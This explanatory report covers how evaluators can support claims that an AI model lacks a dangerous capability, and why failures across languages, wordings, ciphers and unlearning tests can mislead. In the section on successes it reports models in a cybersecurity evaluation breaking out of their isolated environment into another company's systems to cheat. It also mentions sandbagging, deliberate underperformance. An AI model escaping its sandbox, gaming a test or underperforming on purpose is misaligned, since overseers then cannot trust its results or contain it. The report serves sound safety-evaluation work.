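# Sampling the input space when certifying that an AI model lacks a capability

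## What it means to certify that a capability is absent

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to serious harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, and government institutes and independent groups also run them. Evaluators often hope to conclude that the model lacks the capability. Certifying that a capability is absent means stating this definitely and backing the statement with evidence that someone else could check.

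Certifying that a capability is absent is difficult because the evaluator has to draw a conclusion about all possible inputs from a small sample. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ different inputs of only twenty tokens, and current models accept inputs many thousands of times longer. Many also take images and sound, or work through long series of actions with software tools. An evaluator can try a few thousand inputs, perhaps a few million.

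### Capability, willingness and protection

When people say a model "can" do something, they may mean several different things. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) proposed in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they leave open whether a model is an agent. In their running example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. His judgments get worse in a badly lit room, but we wouldn't say he has lost the skill. Models show the same gap between competence and performance, since their scores change with the wording of a question, the tools available and the procedure that picks each word of the answer.

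For safety purposes, a capability is what a model can do under the most favorable conditions a user could find, because the person to worry about is the one who finds them.

A model's willingness to do something is separate from its ability to do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses "propensity" for a model's systematic behavioral tendencies, such as flattery, and notes that tests often confuse propensity with capability or refusal. A model that rarely writes malicious code in ordinary use may still write it well on request.

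Safeguards can also make a capability seem absent. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and place filters around them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide of a measurement network that joins nine countries and the European Union, defines safeguards as technical measures that keep users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. A model that declines every question about a pathogen may know nothing about it or a great deal, and the refusals look the same either way. Some developers therefore run capability tests on a helpful-only model, which is a version trained without refusals, or on a version with far fewer of them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body, explains that ordinary safety training hides capabilities that even people with few resources could reach by getting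 around the refusals or training the model a little further. If someone steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and removes the safeguards, a finding that the safeguards work no longer applies, but a finding that the model lacks the knowledge holds up much better.

### Elicitation, channels and input populations

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's capability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists some methods, including prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Another is a scaffold, a program around the model that feeds its output back to it and lets it work in steps. Evaluators can also put worked examples in the prompt or fine-tune the model by training it further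 on narrower material. UK AISI cites research that estimates the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

Even excellent elicitation may go through only one channel, a channel being one way of putting a task to a model. Harding and Sharadin separate the query, which is the task itself, from the input that carries it, and one query can give rise to any number of inputs. Take the sum of 23 and 34. Besides asking for it in plain English, an evaluator could put it

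- in Welsh;
- as a story about a shepherd who owns 23 sheep and buys 34 more;
- in Roman numerals;
- as a photograph of the sum in someone's handwriting;
- over a conversation, with the first number in one message and the second several messages later.

These versions vary the language, the wording, the encoding, the medium and the conversation set-up. If a model gets all of them right except the photograph, it can add but has trouble with the handwriting. An evaluator who tried only the photograph would see only failures and might report that the model can't add. That mistake is easy to catch here because the model answers correctly through the other channels, but an evaluator testing for a dangerous capability may never have tried the channel that works.

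An input population is the set of inputs that a claim of absence is about, together with a weight for each. Harding and Sharadin use a harmless example to show why the weights matter. If a model will mostly be used to judge whether reviews of romantic comedies are favorable, a fair test should contain a larger share of such reviews. The weights are harder to set for a dangerous capability, because people looking for a way to misuse a model do not send inputs in the proportions that ordinary usage records show.

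### Why successes and failures weigh differently

According to Harding and Sharadin, the working definition of ability among machine-learning practitioners is that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least one set of conditions. Saying that a model lacks the ability therefore means saying that there is no set of conditions under which it does the task reliably, and no list of failures, however long, can establish that. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the same point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, where they say that a success gives a lower bound on what a model can do but failures give no upper bound.

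The main example comes from software security. On a public test of exploiting one kind of memory error, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5 percent of cases. When a project called Naptime gave it a better scaffold, the same model reached 71 percent with a single attempt and 100 percent with several.

That model is now old, but newer models show the same pattern. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, mostly with far larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow and with repeated chances to submit an answer. Scores in cybersecurity, research-level mathematics and some other tests kept rising well past the usual budget, and newer models scored higher at the large budgets. Other benchmarks gained much less from the extra tokens, so a low score does not always mean the budget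 was too small. Agents, which are models that act in a loop with software tools, also give up too early. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, kept two models working on security tasks after they had chosen to stop, and both got further. After declaring a goal impossible, an agent went on to reach it in the same run 10 to 14 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Scoring can go wrong as well. Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a coding task between versions, when it had only begun to format its code differently and the scoring did not handle the change. NAAIMES advises evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs because the model may have misread the instructions, broken the answer format or refused so mildly that an automatic check missed it. The company hosting the model may also be running it in a degraded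 state. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also come from the prompt, the surrounding software, the scorer, a refusal or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.

Successes also need checking, though less than failures do. In another of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. A model may also have memorized the answers, guessed or cheated. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Answers obtained this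 way are little evidence of the skill that the questions were meant to measure, although the break-in itself revealed a good deal about what the models could do.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations using present methods, however thorough, cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. This is hard to dispute as a claim about every conceivable input and technique, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise judged current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Repeated failures are still strong evidence of absence if the test would nearly always have caught the capability, but they are no evidence if the test would have missed it. Barnett and Thiergart also allow that, where the worry is misuse by people, an evaluator need only consider what people could get out of the model, so the value of a negative result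 depends on the claim it has to support.

### Three claims of absence

"The model cannot do this" may mean that the model fails on every possible input. One genuine success in any language or format, with any tool, refutes that claim, even if it uses a technique that nobody had thought of when the evaluator signed the report. Finite testing cannot in general establish the claim, though Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* gives special conditions under which some of the tests can stand in for a whole family of tasks.

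A more modest claim is that the model's success rate lies below a threshold on a defined input population. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, state this as a statistical test. The evaluator fixes a threshold rate $p_0$, runs $n$ independent trials, counts $k$ successes and asks whether the result justifies concluding that the true rate $p$ is below $p_0$. The evaluator has to say whether a trial is a prompt, a conversation or something longer. They applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings lacked the statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims.

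A single success does not necessarily refute a claim of this kind. If the threshold is 1 in 100 and the model succeeds once in 1,000 trials, the claim can stand. Evidence that the true rate reaches the threshold would refute it, and evidence that the trials did not come from the stated population would remove its support. Successes outside that population do not affect whether the claim is true, but they can make it much less useful, as when the population contains only English prompts and someone elicits the capability on the first try in Welsh.

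Adding Welsh to the population may not help, because the success rate is a weighted average, $p = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots$, where $w_i$ is a channel's share of the population and $p_i$ is the success rate in that channel. Suppose Welsh makes up 1 percent of the population, and the model always succeeds in Welsh and never in anything else. Then $p$ is 1 percent. If the threshold is 2 percent, an average claim, which applies the threshold to the population as a whole, is true, but an every-channel claim, which applies it to each tested channel separately, is false.

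People worried about misuse usually mean instead that no user with a given budget of skill, time and money would get the capability out of the model. UK AISI points out that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, in the expertise they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in computing power. McFadyen and colleagues interpret their curves this way, using results at high token budgets as a guide to what well-resourced actors could achieve and results at low budgets as a guide to what everyone else could. The claim also has to be specific about what the user would get. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing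 the multistage work itself. The claim that novices cannot get a workable protocol can therefore be false even if it is true that they cannot get the work done.

The claim is refuted if anyone within the budget elicits the capability, even with an input no evaluator had thought of. A claim about novices still stands if a state laboratory elicits the capability after a year's work. To support the claim, evaluators have to be better at elicitation than the users it covers. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match states, whose abilities are classified. Evaluators gain an advantage from access to fine-tuning and to versions without safety training, but they lose it if the weights leak. Frontier Model Forum notes that elicitation techniques often improve rapidly after a model's release, and suggests leaving a margin for this or treating results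 as valid for a limited time.

A claim about users does not cover a model that acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators of such a model would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, with no human attacker to compare it against. They add that nobody yet knows how to justify the assumption that evaluators have done so.

The claim about every input, if true, would imply the other two, which may be why people confuse them. The other two do not imply each other. A low success rate on a population does not show that a determined user would fail, because such a user builds on partly successful attempts instead of drawing inputs at random. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes a related distinction between measuring average performance, which large samples are suited to, and measuring best-case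 performance, which requires ample resources and someone to work around incidental failures. Conversely, every novice might fail with a model that does very well on prompts only an expert could write.

### Who relies on these claims, and what errors cost

Developers need claims of absence to follow their own rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company's safety framework names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and tests inform the decision on whether a new model has any of them. Governments want to know what a model would enable criminals or hostile states to do. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes close to the claim about users, since it requires elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation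 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Outside reviewers meet these claims in safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, where they are called inability arguments. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that the tests behind these arguments assume the model is performing at its best.

If evaluators wrongly report that a capability is absent, the developer may release the model without the safeguards or security it needs, and nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum considers missing a harmful capability worse than running unnecessary tests, and says developers may therefore send more models than necessary for further assessment. But a developer that wrongly believes a capability is present delays a useful model or adds restrictions that hinder legitimate users, including defenders. CSIS reports that after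 the break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

Accurate measurements can also lead to a wrong conclusion. For example, an evaluator shows that the model's success rate is low on a population of English prompts, and an official concludes from this that nobody can elicit the capability.

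## Testing across languages and rewordings

English prompts can rule out a capability in other languages only if a model that fails in English would also fail in those languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all tests of AI agents are in English. English is usually a model's best language or close to it, but a model can sometimes state a fact in another language that it can't state in English. Even within English, rewording a question can turn a failure into a success.

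### Why an answer can depend on the language

Many facts appear in training text in only one language. German film fans know that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, for example, but hardly anyone writes about this in Korean. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built the *ECLeKTic* test from such facts. They found Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, had a model write questions from them, and translated the 384 questions that passed checking so that each appeared in all 12. When Gemini 2.0 Pro, the strongest model overall, knew an answer in the original language, it could also give it in another language about 65 percent of the time. Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. The model transferred every fact from German to Indonesian, but less than a quarter from Portuguese to Japanese. It also transferred facts out of Hindi (79 percent) more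 easily than into it (60 percent).

Goldman and colleagues could not see the training data, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, avoided this problem by planting their own facts. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, on true news stories in English and false versions of the same stories in one of nine languages. The copy trained on false versions in Hausa repeated the false details in 82% of its answers to Hausa questions, and much less often when questioned in any other language. When the false versions were in one language with plenty of training text, such as German, and the questions were in another, such as French, the false details often appeared in more than 40% of answers.

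A model can use a fact in one language that it learned in another because its internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes from a text, are partly shared between languages. If "dog" and "Hund" produce similar patterns, the model can apply what it learned about one to the other. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that facts sit mainly in a shared space of meanings, and that differences in how scripts are split into tokens add some variation. A model with few tokens for Telugu breaks each Telugu word into many small pieces, so a question takes more tokens than in English. It is unclear how much this harms performance. A preliminary check in *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) found that models whose token counts vary widely between languages do not necessarily have larger gaps in performance.

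A change of language interferes with recalling a fact much more than with understanding a text. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), five models answered questions about a passage that came with the question, in English or in one of 16 other languages. On average, answer-quality scores fell only 0.016 further than they did with Portuguese, the baseline. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received the original article with each ECLeKTic question, its success rate rose from 35 to 94 percent. Telling it only which language the fact came from raised the rate to 41 percent. An evaluator who suspects that a model learned something from Russian sources can add a hint like this with almost no effort.

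### Gaps on parallel tests

A parallel test contains the same questions in every language. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 11,829 difficult multiple-choice questions in each of 29 languages. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8 percent in English and 78.2 in Italian, but 43.2 in Wolof, a language of Senegal. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 79.5 percent in English to 58.6 in Wolof. An earlier test, Global-MMLU, covers 42 languages. Xuan and colleagues point out that its translations come from a mixture of professionals, volunteers and Google Translate, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a bad translation.

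Both tests started from English questions. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) instead collected more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, mostly from local examinations, and translated each one into English. All four commercial models did better on average in the original languages. GPT-5.5 scored 77.5 percent in the original languages and 71.3 in English, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74.5 and 70.2. Most of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did better in English, some by more than ten points.

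The advantage of the original language depended on the subject. For GPT-5.5, it was 9 points on knowledge that circulates mainly within one community, such as folk practices and local historical figures, and under 3 points on questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics. Poor translation may explain part of this, since GPT-5.5 produced the English versions and people did not check all of them.

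Commercial models answered some region-specific questions correctly in English or in the original language, but not in both. In 61 to 73 percent of these cases, depending on the model, the correct answer was in the original language. An evaluator working only in English would have recorded those facts as missing. Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that seemed to be missing altogether, and found that 23 models taken together did no better than chance in either language on 13.6 percent of the region-specific questions.

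None of these questions is about anything dangerous. Most questions about chemistry or computer security are probably like the mathematics questions, where a frontier model loses little by working in English. Questions about a procedure that appears mainly in Russian sources could be more like the local knowledge questions.

Gaps between languages also appear in tasks that need reasoning but no stored facts. Jain and colleagues generated puzzles from short templates that native speakers had checked in seven languages. In one puzzle, the model starts in a room and has to work out where a list of keys will take it. Four models solved nearly all the easy puzzles in every language and almost none of the hardest ones, so the gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty. On the room puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash did up to 53 points worse in Hindi than in English. On a different puzzle, GLM-5.1, a Chinese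 model, did up to 25 points better in Chinese than in English. Equal scores of zero on a hard task therefore do not show that the languages are interchangeable. An evaluator can use easier versions of the task to find the languages in which the model does best, then concentrate on those.

Agents have the same difficulty. Caciolai and colleagues translated tasks in a simulated phone, with email and a calendar, into ten languages and gave seven agents three attempts at each task. Every agent did worse on average outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, solved 82.7 percent of the tasks in English and 73.6 percent in the other languages.

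### False failures from translation and grading

Some of the measured gaps between languages come from mistakes in the tests. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reexamined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 had scored 97.6 percent in English and 80.0 in French. A standard scoring program was reading the French "2.000", which means two thousand, as two. Adjusting the program for French number formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. The English score also rose slightly, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

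People translated the questions, and some of the errors were easy to miss. The German version of a question about how many girls were not in the Girl Scouts left out the word "not". Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45 to 91 percent after the corrections, mainly because the scoring program had not recognized Bengali numerals. But some gaps between languages were real. On the corrected test, the smaller model GPT OSS 20B still scored only 81 percent in Swahili, compared with nearly 100 percent in English.

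Xuan and colleagues' results contain a similar warning sign. One small model, InternLM3-8B, scored 28.9 percent in Serbian and exactly zero in Czech. With ten answer options, guessing would score about 10 percent, so a zero suggests that the scorer failed to parse the model's answers.

Caciolai and colleagues estimated that 55 percent of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 came from the agent, 35 percent from translation and 10 percent from grading. One task asked about calendar events whose titles began with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" with words for job titles, and the agent failed all three attempts in each of those languages, though it succeeded every time in English.

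Consistent failure was a poor sign of inability. Translation errors caused 59 percent of failures on tasks the agent could do in English but never in the other language, compared with 12 percent on tasks it sometimes did in the other language. A faulty question produces failure every time, just as a missing capability does, so evaluators can't assume, as they normally would, that repeated failure is better evidence of a missing capability than occasional failure.

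Peter and colleagues found many faulty questions by checking those that most strong models got wrong. This method works poorly for a capability that all existing models seem to lack, because the models would fail the valid questions too. The evaluator needs translators who know the subject, and should include some easy questions in each language to confirm that the translation and scoring work. The evaluator should also check the graders. Caciolai and colleagues found that a grading model whose instructions contained only English examples could reject a correct answer in another language, so they rewrote the instructions and compared the grades with human judgments in all ten languages.

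### Counting a task as solved if any language solves it

A user can ask a question in several languages, using machine translation if needed, and keep the best answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, measured how much this could raise accuracy. They gave three models difficult multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA test in 17 languages, and counted a question as solved if the model got it right in at least one. Accuracy rose from about 45 percent to about 90 percent.

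Seventeen attempts in English would also have solved more questions than one attempt, so Gao and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts to isolate the effect of language. The figures below show the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in four attempts, averaged over random sets of four.

| Model | Same English question four times | Four English paraphrases | Four languages |
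|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 66.4 | 68.7 | 70.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3 | 71.1 | 75.5 |

If $A_{\text{lang}}(k)$ is the score with $k$ languages and $A_{\text{rep}}(k)$ the score with $k$ English repeats, the gain from language is $A_{\text{lang}}(k) - A_{\text{rep}}(k)$. For Qwen2.5-72B, this gain is 4.1 points at $k = 4$. The model's accuracy rose from an average of 41.5 percent in a single language to 70 percent across four, so most of the rise came from having four attempts. With 17 attempts, the gain from language grew to around 8 points. Machine translations worked about as well as human ones, so evaluators and users can apply the technique without paying for human translation.

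These totals overstate the models' knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so independent random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in four attempts with probability $1 - (3/4)^4$, or 68 percent, and in 17 attempts with probability 99 percent. Comparing languages with English repeats removes only part of the problem, because changing the language may make the guesses more varied. On the MGSM mathematics problems, whose answers are numbers, any-language scoring raised accuracy from about 90 percent to nearly 100. But Peter and colleagues showed that many MGSM failures were due to faulty translations, which trying another language also gets around. The gain from language is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the models in this experiment are now old. Evaluators can get a cleaner estimate from tasks that nobody could complete by luck.

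Whether users benefit also depends on whether they can recognize the right answer. When Gao and colleagues took the most common answer among four attempts, the advantage of using several languages disappeared. Qwen2.5-72B scored 51.7 percent with four languages and 53.6 percent with four English repeats. Having a model judge the answers did not reliably help either. Any-language scoring therefore suits tasks where success is obvious, such as getting a program to run, but it exaggerates what novices would gain from advice they cannot check.

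Repeated attempts in one language do not replace testing in the others. In the agent tests, allowing three attempts instead of one reduced Claude Opus 4.7's performance drop outside English from 14.0 points to 9.1, but most of the other agents kept failing the same tasks.

The model may also reason in a different language from the question. Jain and colleagues found that most of their models tended to reason in English whatever language the puzzle was in. A test with Tamil questions may therefore reveal little about what the model could do if it reasoned in Tamil, so evaluators should record both the language of the question and the language of the reasoning. *ExpLang* (2026) notes in its review of the field that researchers disagree on whether reasoning in other languages helps or harms. The simplest way to impose a language is to start the model's answer with a few words in it, but this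 method is unstable.

### Removing knowledge in one language and testing in another

Developers sometimes try to remove particular knowledge from a model by training it further, which is called unlearning. Unlearning experiments directly test English-only evaluation, because the researchers know the model had the knowledge beforehand.

Lu and Koehn planted false news stories in a model and then tried to remove them. When the stories came from a language other than English, unlearning in English reduced false answers by 90 percent in English but by only 55 percent in the original language. False answers became more common in some languages with little training text, especially Armenian. Unlearning in the original language reduced false answers by 97 percent in that language but increased them by 11 percent in English. Unlearning in 20 unrelated languages increased false answers by 30 percent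 in English and by 117 percent in the languages with little training text. Only unlearning in a mixture of English and the original language removed nearly all the false answers in every language. Someone who tested only in the language used for unlearning would have concluded that all these attempts had worked.

Later studies disagree about how far removal spreads. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning in one language mostly affects that language, with some spread between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* found that removal often spreads at least partly. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that the spread depends on how closely the languages are related, their scripts and how much of the training text each makes up. The same study restored much of the knowledge without retraining by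 adding a simple adjustment to the model's internal state, so the unlearning had suppressed the knowledge but not fully erased it. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) summarizes the field's findings as showing that forgetting across languages is often incomplete, uneven and asymmetric.

*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) took facts that seemed to be gone in one language and tested for them in languages that had not been used in the unlearning. Some facts survived regardless of which of eight languages was checked first. The score for surviving knowledge ranged from 0.05 when the facts seemed to be gone in English to 0.20 when they seemed to be gone in Bengali. Checking only in English therefore missed less than checking only in any other language, but it still missed some of the surviving knowledge.

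When unlearning fails even in English, it can look as if it only failed to transfer to other languages. In one setting in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), English-only unlearning left scores of 0.98 to 1.00 on the targeted facts in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian. But the English scores had fallen only to about 0.9, so there was little forgetting to transfer. Results on unlearning apply mainly to models whose developers have tried to remove something, because a model that was never trained on the dangerous material in any language has no leftover knowledge of it to find.

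### Rewording and reversing a question

Even within a single language, evaluators must choose how to word and format each question. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that formatting alone can move a model's accuracy by tens of points (cited in *The Wording Effect*, 2026). Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model scored highest. One reason, according to *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), is that even a small edit can change how the text is split into tokens, which affects every later step of the computation.

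More recent work suggests that some of this variation came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity arose because rigid scoring rules rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, and they concluded that modern models are steadier than researchers had thought. But *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that only a small fraction of models kept their accuracy when the questions themselves were reworded. Results on newer benchmarks were somewhat steadier, perhaps because models had memorized fewer of the questions. Evaluators should not assume that rewording changes current models' scores by tens of points, but they also can't treat one wording as representative.

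Asking for a fact in the opposite order can also make a model fail. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to answer which band played its first gig there. In this failure, called the reversal curse, training presents a fact as "A stands in relation R to B", and the model cannot produce A from B. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traced the problem to the order in which facts appear in training. The models understood inverse relations, and training on both orders made both kinds of question almost equally easy.

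Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models fail to recall facts they have stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to that fact and had it fill in the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could do this for 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They then asked about each fact in four ways, two in each direction, and counted it as known only if the model usually got all four right. By this standard, the frontier models could not recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts without thinking first. Thinking before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

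The models did worse in the reverse direction on open questions, but not on multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has dangerous knowledge should therefore ask in both directions, let the model think, and add multiple-choice questions or prompts that give the opening of a likely source text. If the model recognizes an answer that it could not produce, it has the knowledge, and a user might elicit it with a better question.

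### Why the best wording matters more than the average

Suppose an evaluator tries 100 wordings of a task. The model always fails with 95 of them and succeeds 60 percent of the time with the other five. Its average success rate is 3 percent, which is the chance of success for someone who picks one wording at random and tries it once. But a user who keeps trying different wordings has a better than even chance of finding one of those five within 14 tries, and can then keep using it. A claim that the model lacks the capability therefore has to be based on its scores with the best wordings.

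The highest observed score is a noisy estimate of the best wording's true success rate. If each of 100 wordings had a true success rate of 5 percent, and the evaluator ran each one 20 times, there would be about an 80 percent chance that at least one succeeded four or more times, giving it an observed success rate of at least 20 percent by luck. The evaluator can correct for this by retesting the best few wordings on fresh trials, and can also report a high quantile, such as the score that only one wording in 20 exceeds. Paraphrases also tend to succeed and fail together, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 independent trials.

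Running every question with every wording is expensive. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called PromptEval that estimates the whole distribution from a small part of the work. It treats the evaluation as a grid, with a row for each prompt and a column for each question, and runs only a scattering of the cells. A statistical model fills in the rest. In its simplest form, the probability that prompt $i$ gets a correct answer to question $j$ is

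$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how helpful the prompt is and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. Each result gives information about both, so the method can estimate a prompt's score on questions that it never ran with that prompt. Averaging across each row gives a score for every prompt, and the quantiles follow from those scores.

On several popular benchmarks, PromptEval accurately estimated performance across hundreds of prompts, using only as many evaluations as it takes to run two to four prompts in full. For example, testing 200 prompts on 500 questions each would take 100,000 evaluations, while running three prompts in full would take 1,500. The method can also help find the best prompt on a list, which an evaluator can then test more thoroughly.

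PromptEval is less useful for rare capabilities. The simple formula assumes a prompt that helps with one question helps with all of them, so a wording that works for only one dangerous task would barely affect the estimate. The distribution also covers only the prompts on the list, and how to choose that list remains an open problem. If every run fails, the results give no way to tell helpful prompts from unhelpful ones, and any estimate of the best prompt's success rate depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

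## Testing through ciphers, code and other formats

Besides translating or rewording a task, an evaluator can present it as a cipher, a computer program, a table or a set of formal rules. A format can bring out a capability that plain English doesn't, usually because the model learned the skill in that format. In the extreme case, researchers have trained models to show a skill only after a password. But the model has to decode an unfamiliar format before it can start on the task. If it can't, its failure isn't evidence that it would fail at the task itself.

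### Decoding a shift cipher

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter forward in the alphabet by the same number of places. With a shift of three, A becomes D and ZEBRA becomes CHEUD. To decode CHEUD, the reader moves each letter back three places:

- C → B → A → Z (after A, the reader continues from the end of the alphabet)
- H → G → F → E
- E → D → C → B
- U → T → S → R
- D → C → B → A

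If the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, a coded letter $c$ with a shift of $k$ stands for the letter $(c - k) \bmod 26$. With a shift of 3, the C in CHEUD gives $2 - 3 = -1$, which wraps around to 25, or Z.

The procedure is easy, but small errors add up over a long message. A model that gets each letter right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, decodes a five-letter word correctly with probability $0.99^5$, or 95 percent. For a 100-letter message, the probability is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent.

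### How well models decode

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's success at decoding depended on two things that don't affect the procedure. One was how common the cipher is. People in online forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, called rot-13, which is about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of two. GPT-4 did much better with rot-13. When the message "Well, if they don't come, so be it" was encoded with a shift of two, GPT-4 decoded it as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

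Accuracy also depended on how predictable the message was. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13 percent of sentences with unlikely words in a jumbled order. Language models learn to predict likely text, so when some letters are uncertain, the output tends to shift toward a plausible sentence.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode single words written in a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it scored zero at most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to work letter by letter, it averaged 32 percent. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, recovered at shifts above 20, where decoding takes fewer steps forward than back, and jumped at 13. Common words like "shrines" were much easier than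 nonsense like "xcbrouw". When the same puzzle used numbers in place of letters, GPT-4 was nearly perfect. It could therefore do the arithmetic, which a test using only letters would have missed.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview still ranged from 47 percent on the least predictable messages to 92 percent on the most predictable. The model also used far more tokens on a rare shift than on rot-13, even where its accuracy was about the same. A tight token limit could therefore make a model fail on a rare cipher that it could otherwise decode.

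Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *CipherBank*. They gave 18 models three examples of a cipher and asked them to work out the rule and decode a new text, with no credit for partly correct answers. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 45 percent over nine ciphers. It decoded 83 percent of the texts in rot-13 but only 2 percent in the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword sets the shift for each letter. When Li and colleagues added noise to the most predictable texts, Claude's score fell from 59 to 25 percent. Telling the models which cipher was used raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 32 points but Claude's by only 5, so many of DeepSeek-R1's failures came from not identifying the rule.

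Those models are now old, and newer ones decode the most common encodings with little difficulty. In a control experiment in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64, which writes computer data with 64 ordinary characters. They also recovered at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal, which uses 16. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on likely seven-letter words encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. GPT-4o decoded 79.5 percent, and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4 percent.

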